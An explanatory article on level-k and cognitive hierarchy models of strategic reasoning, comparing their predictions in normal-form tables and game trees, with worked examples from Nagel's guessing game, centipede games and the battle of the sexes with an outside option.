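# Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models in sequential games: normal form versus extensive form

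## What are level-k models, game trees and normal forms?

Level-k models describe how people choose when the result also depends on other people's choices. They come from behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that compares the predictions of game theory with what people actually do, mostly in laboratory experiments. A game is any situation, such as an auction or a wage negotiation, with players, a set of choices for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no single player could gain by switching. To reach one without practice, each player has to choose well given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs have to be correct. Level-k models keep the first requirement for most players and drop the second. A player reasons through a limited number of steps and assumes everyone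 else reasons through fewer.

Economists developed these models for games in which everyone chooses at once, largely because the experiments behind them used such games. In sequential games such as chess or bargaining, players take turns and observe each other's moves, so a player may see her opponent make a move she believed he would never make. Researchers have proposed several conflicting ways to extend the models to sequential games, and under some of them the prediction depends on whether the game is written as a tree of moves or as a table of strategies.

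### The guessing game

The standard illustration is a game that Nagel (1995) ran as an experiment in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. In groups of 15 to 18, each person wrote down a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to p times the average of all the numbers won 20 German marks (about $13). Everybody knew the value of p, which was 1/2 in some sessions, 2/3 in others, and 4/3 in a third set.

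If p = 2/3, the winning target cannot exceed 66.7, because the average cannot exceed 100. A guess above 66.7 therefore never does better than 66.7. If everyone recognizes this and guesses at most 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4. Repeating the argument indefinitely leaves only zero, the game's single Nash equilibrium. In Nagel's first rounds with p = 1/2 or p = 2/3, nobody chose zero and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. The average first guess was 36.7 when p was 2/3 and 27.1 when it was 1/2.

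Nagel's explanation starts from a player who does not think about the others at all. If he picks a number at random, with every number equally likely, his guess is 50 on average. Someone who expects a room full of such people should aim at 50p. Someone who expects a room full of people aiming at 50p should aim at 50p², and in general

level k guesses 50 × pᵏ.

With p = 2/3 the sequence runs 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9 and on towards zero. (It is slightly too high, because a player's own guess also moves the average. With 15 players, the exact reply to an expected average of 50 is about 32.6. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects tried to work this out.)

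The first-round guesses clustered around these numbers more than chance would explain, though they did not fall exactly on them. In the sessions with p = 1/2 and p = 2/3, almost half the guesses were close to step 1 or step 2, and between 6 and 10 percent were at step 3 or beyond.

### Level-0, level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

The hierarchy starts with the **level-0 player**, who does not reason strategically. Modellers usually assume that he chooses at random with equal probabilities, partly because this rule applies to any game without adjustment. In the **level-k model**, each player above level 0 is certain that her opponents are exactly one level below her, and she plays a best reply to how such opponents would play. Level-1 players expect level-0 opponents, level-2 players expect level-1 opponents, and so on.

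Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, treat level-0 players as existing only in the beliefs of level-1 players. They remark that "level-k best response" would be a better name than "level-k thinking", since nobody knows how the levels relate to what happens in the human brain.

Higher levels come closer to equilibrium in the guessing game, but not in every game. Schipper and Zhou trace stepwise reasoning to a 1928 passage by the economist Oskar Morgenstern about Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is fleeing to Dover by train and gets off at an earlier station because he expects Moriarty to overtake him and wait at Dover. A cleverer Moriarty would have gone to the earlier station, a still cleverer Holmes would then have stayed on the train, and so on without end. Schipper and Zhou work through a similar small game with two choices for each player. One player's best choices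 at levels 1 to 4 are up, down, down and up, and at level 5 both players return to their level-1 choices.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed what a player believes about the others. In their **cognitive hierarchy (CH)** model, a level-k player expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels. Write f(h) for the true share of level-h players in the population. A level-k player's belief about the share of level-h players is then

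$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{f(0)+f(1)+\dots+f(k-1)} \quad \text{for } h<k,$$

and zero for every h from k upwards. She knows the true proportions among the people who think less than she does, and rescales them so that they sum to one. Her mistake is to leave out everybody who thinks as much as she does or more. Camerer and colleagues defend the omission as ordinary overconfidence, combined with the limits of working memory.

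The formula needs a distribution of levels. Each extra step of reasoning requires all the computations of the step before and then some, so the share of level-k players relative to level k−1 ought to fall as k rises. If that ratio falls in proportion to 1/k, the result is the Poisson distribution,

$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\,\tau^{k}}{k!},$$

which has a single parameter τ, the average level in the population. Camerer and colleagues suggested τ = 1.5 as a working value for new games. The table applies it to the guessing game with p = 2/3, on the simplification that each player aims at two thirds of the average she expects and ignores her own effect on it.

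| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the CH model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | random, average 50 | random, average 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two models agree about levels 0 and 1 but differ from level 2 on. A level-2 player in the CH model thinks that 40 percent of the others are level-0 and 60 percent level-1, so she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. CH guesses change little at higher levels because players at every level above 0 still expect some random guessers. The average CH guess across the whole population is between 33 and 34, and groups in experiments usually average between 20 and 35.

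As a player's level rises, her beliefs get closer to the truth in the CH model but further from it in the level-k model, since a level-6 player there is certain that she faces level-5 players, almost none of whom exist. Camerer and colleagues count this against the level-k model, though they report that it fits their data about as well as the CH model does.

The value of 1.5 roughly summarizes estimates that vary a lot. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, the best-fitting τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, but it was 3.7 for an audience of game theorists and close to zero for students at a community college. About 60 estimates from other kinds of game had a median of 1.55, with the middle half between 0.98 and 2.21. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimated τ at 1.25 from a pilot with 16 participants, in a game where players move in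 turn.

### A game tree with four nodes

The **extensive form**, or game tree, describes a sequential game by specifying who moves when, what each player knows when they move, and what every player receives at the end of each possible course of play.

The centipede game is a compact example. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced it in 1981 to show how implausible the textbook solution of such a game can be, and the name came later, from a version with 100 moves. Two players take turns. Whoever has the move can stop, which ends the game and gives her the larger of two sums, or pass, which makes both sums grow and hands the move to the other player. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, study a linear version in which each pass adds a fixed amount c to both sums. A player who stops at move j receives 1 + (j − 1)c, and the other receives (j − 1)c.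 With two moves for each player (S = 2 in their notation) and c = 0.75, the payoffs are these:

| How the game ends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at node 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 2 stops at node 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Player 1 stops at node 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Player 2 stops at node 4 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 3 |

A **node** is a point in the tree where a player moves, and this tree has four. Player 1 moves at nodes 1 and 3, and player 2 at nodes 2 and 4. An **information set** groups the nodes that the mover cannot tell apart. In the centipede game, both players see every move, so each information set contains one node.

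This no longer holds if player 1 seals her plan in an envelope (stop at node 1, stop at node 3, or never stop) and player 2 has to choose his own plan without opening it. In the tree for this new game, player 1 first chooses one of three branches, and player 2 has a node at the end of each. He cannot know which node he is at, so the three form a single information set. Games in which everyone moves at once therefore have trees too. For this reason, Battigalli (2023), in *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form*, rejects the terms "extensive-form games" and "normal-form games". In his usage, games differ in whether players move in sequence or simultaneously, and a form is a way of writing a game down.

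### Solving the tree from the end

**Backward induction** solves a tree from its last moves to its first. At node 4, player 2 can stop for 3.25 or pass and receive 3, so he stops. Player 1 can work this out at node 3, where stopping gives her 2.5 and passing would give her 2.25, so she stops. At node 2, player 2 gets 1.75 by stopping and would get 1.5 by passing, because player 1 would stop next, so he stops too. At node 1, player 1 gets 1 by stopping and would get 0.75 by passing, so she stops. The players receive 1 and 0, although passing at every node would have given them 4 and 3.

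At each node, a player who passes loses 1 − c = 0.25, compared with stopping immediately, if her opponent stops on the next move. If her opponent also passes and she stops on her next turn, she gains 2c = 1.5. So the solution depends on each player being certain that the other will stop at the next chance, and a modest doubt is enough to make passing attractive. Lin and Palfrey note that in the many experiments on centipede games, players rarely stop at the first node.

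### Full strategies, reduced strategies and the two tables

Backward induction required working out what player 1 would do at node 3, even though her own choice at node 1 means that the game never gets there. A **full strategy** specifies in advance a choice at every information set where the player might have to move, including those that her own earlier moves rule out. Player 1 has two nodes with two options at each, so she has four full strategies: stop–stop, stop–pass, pass–stop and pass–pass, with the choice at node 1 written first. Stop–stop and stop–pass both end the game immediately, but the difference between them matters for player 2's reasoning, because what he should do at node 2 depends on what he thinks player 1 would do at node 3.

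The **normal form** is a table of the payoffs from every combination of full strategies. For the four-node centipede it has sixteen cells, with player 1's payoff first in each:

| Player 1 (nodes 1, 3) | Player 2 (nodes 2, 4): stop–stop | stop–pass | pass–stop | pass–pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop–stop | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| stop–pass | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| pass–stop | 0.75, 1.75 | 0.75, 1.75 | 2.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 1.5 |
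| pass–pass | 0.75, 1.75 | 0.75, 1.75 | 2.25, 3.25 | 4, 3 |

The first two rows are identical, and so are the first two columns. Two of a player's strategies are equivalent if they lead to the same play whatever the opponent does. Merging equivalent strategies gives the player's reduced strategies, and the resulting table is the **reduced normal form**. Here each player has three reduced strategies: stop at the first opportunity, stop at the second, or never stop.

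| Player 1 | Player 2: stop at node 2 | Stop at node 4 | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at node 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Stop at node 3 | 0.75, 1.75 | 2.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Never stop | 0.75, 1.75 | 2.25, 3.25 | 4, 3 |

The tables keep everything needed for equilibrium analysis. In both, as in the tree, every Nash equilibrium ends with player 1 stopping at node 1. If the players start from the bottom right cell and take turns improving their own payoffs, player 2 switches to stopping at node 4 (for 3.25 instead of 3), player 1 then switches to stopping at node 3, player 2 to node 2, and player 1 to node 1. These are the same steps as in backward induction.

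Merging full strategies into reduced ones matters when a player chooses at random. If a player picks among her four full strategies with equal probability, two stop at the first opportunity, one stops at the second and one never stops, so the reduced strategies have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Tossing a fair coin at each node gives the same probabilities. If she instead picks among the three reduced strategies with equal probability, each has probability 1/3, so she is less likely to stop at her first opportunity and more likely never to stop. Battigalli gives the general count for a centipede with n nodes for each player, which has 2ⁿ full strategies but only n + 1 reduced ones. With six nodes each, that is 64 against 7. Level-0 players are assumed to choose at random, so merging strategies changes their behavior and can change the models' predictions for players at every higher level.

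### Two ways of running the experiment

The same distinction arises in laboratory experiments, depending on how subjects enter their choices. Under the **direct-response method**, each subject chooses a move only when her turn comes. Under the **strategy method**, subjects commit in advance to a plan, usually a reduced strategy. Reinhard Selten proposed a more elaborate version of this method in 1967.

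Experimenters like the strategy method because it produces data at nodes that play seldom reaches. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, describe a game in which 66 first movers could either end the game or leave the decision to a second player. Only five left it to the second player, so direct response would have yielded five observations of second players' choices, while the strategy method yielded 66. Asking for full strategies is much rarer, as Hu and colleagues point out, because a subject who has just chosen to stop at node 1 must then also say what she would do at node 3.

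## Why were the models built for simultaneous moves?

The economists who developed level-k models wanted to describe how people play a game for the first time. After a few rounds, people can copy whatever worked last time without reasoning about anyone else. The experiments therefore needed games that people play without feedback, and in which researchers can infer from a choice how far the player has reasoned. Simultaneous-move games suit this purpose, whereas in a sequential game a player gets feedback even the first time she plays, because she sees her opponent's earlier moves.

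### First guesses and later guesses

Nagel's groups played her guessing game four times, and after each round she wrote all the numbers and the winning target on the blackboard. She analyzed the first round separately because it was the only one in which players knew nothing about one another's behavior. She counted a guess as step n if it fell in an interval around 50pⁿ, from 50pⁿ⁺¹ᐟ⁴ to 50pⁿ⁻¹ᐟ⁴. With p = 2/3, step 1 covered guesses from 30 to 37, step 2 from 20 to 25, and step 3 from 13 to 16. About a quarter of the guesses in those sessions were at step 2, which also included the best possible guess (about 25).

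In later rounds the previous round's average replaced 50 as the natural starting point. Guesses fell quickly, and by the fourth round with p = 1/2 more than half were below 1. But players were not reasoning more deeply, since step 2, measured from the previous average, remained the most common step in every round, apart from a few individual sessions. Nagel found that a simpler rule fitted better: people who had aimed too high relative to the previous average aimed lower next time, and people who had aimed too low aimed higher. About 73 percent of adjustments went in the predicted direction. So even in the experiment that made level-k reasoning famous, the levels mainly explained the first round, and a theory of learning better explained the later ones.

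### Reading levels from matrix games

In the guessing game, a single guess from 0 to 100 reveals a player's level. Most other experiments used matrix games, in which one player picks a row of a payoff table while the other picks a column. One choice from a small table reveals much less, so each subject has to play many tables. The following game comes from *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2000; published in *Econometrica* in 2001). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

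| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 53, 86 | 24, 19 |
| Middle | 79, 57 | 42, 73 |
| Bottom | 28, 23 | 71, 50 |

A level-1 Row player expects Left and Right with equal probability. Her average payoffs from the three rows are 38.5, 60.5 and 49.5, so she picks Middle. A level-1 Column player expects each row with equal probability and picks Left, which gives him an average of 55.3, compared with 47.3 for Right. At level 2, Row expects Left and again picks Middle, while Column expects Middle and switches to Right. Choices in this game can therefore distinguish level 1 from level 2 for Column but not for Row. At level 3, Row expects Right and picks Bottom, while Column still expects Middle and picks Right. Bottom and Right are also the game's only Nash equilibrium, so level 3 cannot be distinguished from equilibrium play for either player.

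Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave 18 such games to 45 students who had never studied game theory. The students faced changing partners and learned no results until the end, when each was paid for one game drawn at random. The computer hid the payoffs in boxes that students had to open one at a time with the mouse, and it recorded the order. These records help identify levels because a level-1 player needs only her own payoffs, while a level-2 player has to examine all her opponent's payoffs to work out his level-1 choice, and then compare her own payoffs given that choice.

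The researchers then estimated how common each of nine decision rules was, assuming that every subject followed one rule throughout but sometimes slipped and chose at random. A subject following one of these rules, D1, ignores any choice that is worse for the opponent than some other choice whatever the subject does, and treats the opponent's remaining choices as equally likely.

| Decision rule | Share, from choices alone | Share, from choices and look-ups |
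|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 24.0% (including optimists) | 44.8% |
| Level 2 | 49.6% | 44.1% |
| D1 | 17.5% | 0% |
| Equilibrium | 4.4% | 0% |
| All others | 4.4% | 11.1% |

The optimists in the table aim for their highest possible payoff. In these 18 games that always led to the same choice as level 1, so only the look-ups could separate the two groups. From choices alone, the researchers could match 38 of the 45 subjects to one rule with a probability of at least 90 percent.

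The evidence that most people reason one or two steps is strong, but the exact shares are less certain. The researchers left out level 3 because its choices match equilibrium in all 18 games, so any level-3 subjects would look like equilibrium players. The large shift from D1 to level 1 also depends on their assumptions about how people search for information.

Equilibrium predicted choices poorly when it required several steps of reasoning. In games with the structure above, subjects in Row's position made the equilibrium choice only 10 times out of 90. Twelve other students, first taught to find equilibria, made it 21 times out of 24. This suggests that the untrained students could do the calculation but did not think to, or did not expect their opponents to do it. The comparison is imperfect because the trained students earned money for correct answers instead of for their results against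 an opponent, and more than half of the recruits for that group failed the entry test.

Stahl and Wilson had run similar experiments earlier, and their results show how much the shares depend on which rules the researcher allows. *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (Stahl and Wilson 1994) studied 40 subjects and allowed for levels 0, 1 and 2 and for equilibrium players. By the count of Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 35 subjects fitted one of these types with at least 90 percent probability, with 18 at level 2, 9 equilibrium players and 8 at level 1. *On Players Models of Other Players* (Stahl and Wilson 1995) used tables with three choices for each player and added a "worldly" type, who plays a best reply to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. Of its 48 subjects, 38 fitted one type. Seventeen were worldly, 9 were at level 1, 6 were at level 0, 5 were equilibrium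 players and only 1 was at level 2. Costa-Gomes and colleagues think the new type is the main reason level 2 almost disappeared.

Camerer and colleagues built the cognitive hierarchy model for the same kind of data. They titled an earlier version of their paper *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*. The 33 matrix games they fitted included 12 from Stahl and Wilson and 13 from Costa-Gomes and colleagues, and subjects had played each of the 33 once, without feedback.

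Camerer and colleagues also tested a game in which 12 players decide at the same moment whether to enter a market. With room for four, for example, each entrant earns $1 if no more than four people enter and nothing otherwise. Staying out pays 50 cents. A level-1 player expects about half of the others to enter, so she stays out. A level-2 player with τ = 1.5 expects the level-1 players to stay out and only about a fifth of the others to enter, so she enters. They call such a game "pseudo-sequential" because the higher levels behave as if they moved after the lower levels and had seen their choices. In the model, then, the order of reasoning partly substitutes for the order of moves in a sequential game.

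### One belief, which nothing tests

Simultaneous moves also make the models formally simpler. A level-k player needs only one belief, which assigns a probability to each strategy her opponent might use. She forms it before play, chooses her best reply, and the game ends. If her opponent does something she thought impossible, she finds out when she has no decision left to make, so the modeller never has to specify how she would revise her belief.

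Simultaneous moves are convenient for level-k models because the players' beliefs are rigid. From level 2 upwards, a player who is certain of her opponents' level gives probability zero to every strategy that is not a best reply at that level. In a simultaneous game, such a belief can at worst lead to a poor choice, whereas in a sequential game she may have to choose again after seeing that her belief was wrong.

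The cognitive hierarchy model is less rigid, since every player above level 0 expects to meet some level-0 players, who might do anything. Camerer and colleagues pointed out that no event then has probability zero, which removes the need for special rules about impossible events. They also had a statistical reason for this assumption, because if a model gives probability zero to even one choice that a subject made, the likelihood of the whole data set is zero. A player in a sequential game still has to revise her estimate of her opponent's level as she sees his moves, but in a simultaneous game she sees no moves before she chooses.

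### Does a table leave anything out?

The restriction to simultaneous games also looked harmless because of a long-standing view in game theory that every sequential game can be studied as a simultaneous one. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern reduced game trees to tables of full strategies. A full strategy already covers whatever a player might learn during play, so she loses nothing by choosing it before the game begins. In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued that even the reduced normal form contains everything that matters for fully rational players. If they are right, level-k reasoning needs no special version for trees, because one can write out the table and apply the hierarchy to it.

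A short calculation supports the view. Let h be an information set that a player expects to reach with probability P(h). The expected payoff of her plan s is

$$U(s) = P(h)\,E[\text{payoff} \mid h \text{ is reached}] + (1 - P(h))\,E[\text{payoff} \mid h \text{ is not reached}].$$

If she changes only what she would do at h and afterwards, only the first expectation changes. So any change that would be an improvement once she reaches h is also an improvement when she makes her plan, and she would still want to follow the best plan in the table during play.

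The calculation fails when P(h) = 0, because the first term disappears and every choice at h has the same expected payoff in advance. In the four-node centipede game, suppose player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop at node 1. He then expects a payoff of 0 from all four of his full strategies, so the table gives him no reason to prefer one. But if player 1 passes, player 2 has to choose between taking 1.75 immediately and continuing, and the choice affects his payoff. Equilibrium theorists have long worried about choices at points that play should never reach. The problem is more pressing for level-k models because players' beliefs are often wrong, so play can easily reach such points.

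The arguments for using the normal form assume that players reason perfectly, but these models include level-0 players, whose behavior changes when strategies are merged. The referee story also assumes that planning takes no effort, but someone who reasons only one or two steps ahead may well not think through dozens of full strategies before the game begins.

### Which game trees are safe?

The standard level-k model therefore works without trouble in sequential games where no player can observe a move that her belief ruled out. These include games where players move one after another but cannot see earlier moves, as when player 1 seals her plan in an envelope. They also include games where every strategic player is at level 1, provided that level-0 players choose each available move with positive probability, because level-1 players then consider every move possible. An unexpected move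 also causes little trouble for a player who moves last and has seen all earlier moves, since she has nothing left to predict and can choose the action with the highest payoff.

Some researchers applied level-k models to game trees before there was a general theory for doing so. Toshiji Kawagoe and Hirokazu Takizawa published such work from 2005, and Dale Stahl and Ernan Haruvy followed with a study of two-stage games in 2008. In *Level-k Analysis of Experimental Centipede Games* (2010), Kawagoe and Takizawa remarked that few papers had applied level-k models to games of that kind, and they limited their own analysis to the first round of each experiment. Play in a centipede game can contradict a player's beliefs, since she may be certain that her opponent will stop at his next move and then see him pass. As late as 2024, Lin and Palfrey wrote that the models had been applied almost exclusively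 to games with simultaneous moves.

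## What goes wrong when an opponent makes an unexpected move?

The standard level-k model works for the four-node centipede game up to level 4. At level 5, player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop immediately. If player 1 passes instead, player 2 has to decide whether to stop or pass, but the model does not specify what he now believes about her.

### The centipede game, level by level

A level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to toss a coin at each node, which means stopping at node 2 with probability 1/2, at node 4 with probability 1/4, and never with probability 1/4. Her three reduced strategies have these expected payoffs:

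- Stop at node 1: 1
- Stop at node 3: ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 2.5 = 1.625
- Never stop: ½ × 0.75 + ¼ × 2.25 + ¼ × 4 = 1.94

So a level-1 player 1 never stops. A level-1 player 2 makes the same kind of calculation. Half the time, player 1 stops at node 1 and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2's expected payoff is 0.88 if he stops at node 2, 1.19 if he stops at node 4, and 1.13 if he never stops, so he plans to stop at node 4.

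Above level 1, each player is certain what the other will do, and the best reply to an opponent who stops is to stop one move earlier. A level-2 player 1 expects player 2 to stop at node 4, so she stops at node 3 for 2.5 instead of passing for 2.25. A level-2 player 2 expects player 1 never to stop, so he still stops at node 4. A level-3 player 1 therefore also stops at node 3, but a level-3 player 2 now expects her to stop there. He stops at node 2 for 1.75, because waiting would give him 1.5. A level-4 player 1 expects that and stops at node 1, where she gets 1 instead of 0.75.

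| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never stops | stops at node 4 |
| 2 | stops at node 3 | stops at node 4 |
| 3 | stops at node 3 | stops at node 2 |
| 4 | stops at node 1 | stops at node 2 |
| 5 | stops at node 1 | every plan pays 0 |

A level-5 player 2 believes that he faces a level-4 player 1, who ends the game before player 2 can move, so in the normal form he has no reason to prefer one of his plans over another.

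Modellers usually assume that an indifferent player chooses at random, which, as Lin and Palfrey point out, gives every game a unique solution. In this game, the solution is a strange cycle in which the players' choices repeat every six levels. A level-5 player 2 who picks one of his full strategies at random behaves exactly like a level-0 player. A level-6 player 1, expecting to meet him, repeats the level-1 calculation and chooses never to stop. At level 7, both players are back to their level-1 choices.

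If the model instead leaves the tie open, a level-6 player 1 may believe anything about player 2's plan. Her best plan is to stop at node 1 if he stops at node 2, to stop at node 3 if he stops at node 4, and never to stop if he never stops. The model therefore makes no prediction about her play.

### A refuted belief

The tie in the table comes from a real gap in the model. Suppose that player 1 does pass at node 1 and the level-5 player 2 has to move. His payoffs are no longer all the same. If q is the probability that player 1 will pass again at node 3, he gets

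- 1.75 if he stops now,
- 1.5 + 1.75q if he passes and then stops at node 4.

Passing is better if q is greater than 1/7. A level-1 player 1 would certainly pass again, so he should pass. A player 1 at level 2 or 3 would stop at node 3, so he should stop now. Against a level-0 player, passing is worth about 2.38, so he should pass. His best choice depends entirely on which kind of player he thinks would have passed at node 1, and his original belief does not help him decide. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, does not help either:

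$$P(\text{level 4} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{level 4}) \times P(\text{level 4})}{P(\text{pass})} = \frac{0 \times 1}{0}.$$

The formula is undefined because he gave the pass a probability of zero.

A level-5 player 2 is certain that player 1 will stop at node 1, so a pass would surprise him, even though it is very likely. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, player 1 passes there more than 80 percent of the time, because level-0 players pass half the time and players at levels 1 to 3 always pass.

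However, fewer than 2 percent of players reach level 5 in that distribution. In longer centipede games, the problem arises only at even higher levels. With S moves for each player, player 1 stops at node 1 only from level 2S, so a pass can surprise player 2 only from level 2S + 1, which is level 7 in a six-node game. If the centipede were the only example, a modeller could reasonably ignore the problem.

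### One level and no memory

Lin and Palfrey call this situation a "logical conundrum" and trace it to two assumptions. Players start out certain of their opponents' level, and they ignore what earlier moves reveal about those opponents.

To learn about an opponent's level from an unexpected move, a player must both pay attention to the history and begin with a belief that allows for more than one level. Suppose that player 2 pays attention to player 1's moves but began certain that she was at level 4. He notices the pass, but his belief includes no other level to which he could shift probability. Now suppose that he began by thinking that levels 0 and 4 were equally likely, but he ignores the history. A level-4 player 1 never passes at node 1, so after a pass he should be certain that she is at level 0. Instead, he still thinks the two levels are equally likely.

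Lin and Palfrey present concentrated beliefs as an obstacle to applying the standard model to game trees, and drop them. Schipper and Zhou reply that a theory can keep concentrated beliefs if it adds a rule for replacing a belief when a move refutes it. Both sides accept that the standard model is incomplete without a change of this kind.

### Plans that stop being best

Player 2 cannot avoid the difficulty by making a full plan before the game begins, as the normal form assumes. Battigalli explains why by distinguishing two standards for a plan. An *ex ante best reply* has the highest expected payoff before anyone moves. A *weakly sequential best reply* must also be the best way to continue from every node that the plan does not rule out, given what the player believes on reaching that node.

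Battigalli proves that the two standards coincide if the player assigns positive probability to every strategy of his opponents. The standard level-k model does not guarantee this from level 2 upwards.

The standards differ widely for the level-5 player 2. All four of his full strategies are ex ante best replies, including pass–pass, in which he never stops. Node 2 is his first node, so none of the four prevents play from reaching it. At that node, pass–pass is worth 1.5 + 1.5q. If q is above zero, he would get more by passing and then stopping at node 4. If q is zero, pass–pass gives him 1.5, which is less than the 1.75 from stopping immediately. So no belief about player 1 makes pass–pass optimal at node 2, although it was a best reply before play began.

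Battigalli concludes that applying level-k reasoning to the normal form cannot be equivalent to any reasonable version of the model for sequential games. A version for sequential games needs a theory of how players revise their beliefs after an unexpected move, and the normal form cannot include one.

### Reny's game

So far the gap has affected only players at level 5 and above. Schipper and Zhou show that it can arise at much lower levels and can change the predicted outcome. Their example is a variant of the centipede game from a 1992 article by the economist Philip Reny. Each player again has two moves, but stopping immediately is now attractive enough that player 1 does it even at level 1.

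The four-node centipede game behaves in the same way if player 1's payoff for stopping at node 1 rises from 1 to 3 and everything else stays as it was. (These are not Reny's own payoffs, but they produce the same best replies in the normal form at each level.)

At level 1, player 1 stops at node 1, because 3 is more than the 1.94 she could expect from never stopping. The level-1 player 2 plans to stop at node 4, as before. The level-2 player 1 expects this, so she could get at most 2.5 by going on, and she also stops at node 1. But the level-2 player 2 is now certain that she will stop at node 1, so every plan gives him the same payoff, as it does for the level-5 player in the original game.

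At level 3, the model therefore puts no limits on what player 1 may expect from player 2. If she expects him never to stop, her best reply is never to stop either, which gets her 4. If she expects him to stop at either of his nodes, her best reply is to stop at node 1. The normal-form model at first predicted only that the game ends at node 1, but from level 3 on it also allows player 1 to pass every time.

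Analyzing the game tree removes this extra possibility. If player 1 passes at node 1, the level-2 player 2 knows that she is not at level 1, because level-1 players stop there. Suppose he concludes that she is at level 0, the only lower level left, and is choosing at random. Passing is then worth about 2.38 to him and stopping is worth 1.75, so he passes and plans to stop at node 4. A level-3 player 1 who expects this can get no more than 2.5 by passing, so she stops at node 1 for 3. When player 2 has a definite belief at node 2, the predicted outcome is the same at every level.

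The difference depends on leaving the tie open, as Schipper and Zhou do. If the level-2 player 2 breaks it at random, a level-3 player 1 faces an opponent who tosses a coin, just as she did at level 1, and stops at node 1. In this game, random tie-breaking happens to give the same outcome as the analysis of the tree, but in the original centipede it makes a level-6 player behave like a beginner. A rule for breaking ties in the normal form is therefore a poor substitute for an account of what a player believes after an unexpected move.

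At level 2, only player 2's plan is in doubt here, and it does not affect the outcome because player 1 stops first. Schipper and Zhou argue that plans still matter in experiments that use the strategy method, where subjects have to state them. They also give an example in which the possible outcomes already differ at level 2, using a game from earlier work by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Schipper. In that game, a level-2 player 1 expects player 2 to leave at his first opportunity, so all her plans are equally good in the normal form. One of them leads to payoffs of 5 for her and −10 for him. In the tree, if he surprises her by continuing, she concludes that he is choosing at random. Her only best choice at her next node then rules out that outcome.

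### Giving up a sure payoff

The most widely studied example is the battle of the sexes with an outside option. In the ordinary battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice, B or S, but player 1 prefers that both choose B and player 2 prefers that both choose S. In the version with an outside option, player 1 moves first and can choose Out, which ends the game and gives her a fixed payoff. If she chooses In, player 2 sees this, and then both choose B or S at the same time.

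In version I of Schipper and Zhou's game, Out gives player 1 a payoff of 3. In version II it gives her 2. In both versions, she likes coordinating on B better than Out, and Out better than coordinating on S. Choosing B after In is worth 2.5 to her on average if player 2 chooses at random. The following payoffs fit this description, with player 1's payoff first:

| After In | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses S |
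|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses B | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

In version I, a level-1 player 1 chooses Out, which gives her 3, because In followed by B is worth only 2.5 to her. A level-1 player 2 expects random choices and prefers S, which is worth 2.5 to him once she is in, compared with 0.5 for B. A level-2 player 1 expects him to choose S, so In would give her at most 1, and she also chooses Out.

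A level-2 player 2 is certain that player 1 will choose Out. He therefore expects the same payoff whatever he does, so both B and S are best responses in the normal form. If she goes in, his belief is wrong and his choice matters a lot. With these payoffs, B is better for him if he thinks she will choose B with probability above 5/6, and S is better if the probability is lower.

He can interpret her move in two natural ways, which lead to opposite choices. He may conclude that she is not thinking strategically and will choose between B and S at random, in which case he should choose S. Or he may reason that giving up a certain 3 only makes sense if she hopes for 5, so she must be planning to choose B, and he should too. This second argument is an example of **forward induction**, which means inferring an opponent's next move from the reasoning that would explain her past moves. The standard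 model does not favor either interpretation.

In version II, Out is worth only 2, so a level-1 player 1 goes in and chooses B for an expected 2.5. A level-2 player 2 expects this and chooses B. A level-2 player 1 expects a level-1 opponent who chooses S, so she takes Out. The level-3 player 2 is the first to be certain that she will stay out. If she goes in, he knows that she is not at level 2. He should then choose B if he thinks she is at level 1, because she would choose B, but S if he thinks she is at level 0, because she would choose at random.

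| Level | Version I: player 1 | Version I: player 2 | Version II: player 1 | Version II: player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Out | S | In, then B | S |
| 2 | Out | undetermined | Out | B |
| 3 | Out, or In then B | undetermined | In, then B | undetermined |

The level-3 entry for player 1 in version I assumes that ties stay open, so she may expect either B or S. If player 2 instead breaks ties at random, player 1 chooses Out because B is again worth 2.5 to her. Schipper and Zhou find the same indeterminacy in a similar game from an experiment by Dieter Balkenborg and Rosemarie Nagel, and say that normal-form level-k reasoning has "no bite" there.

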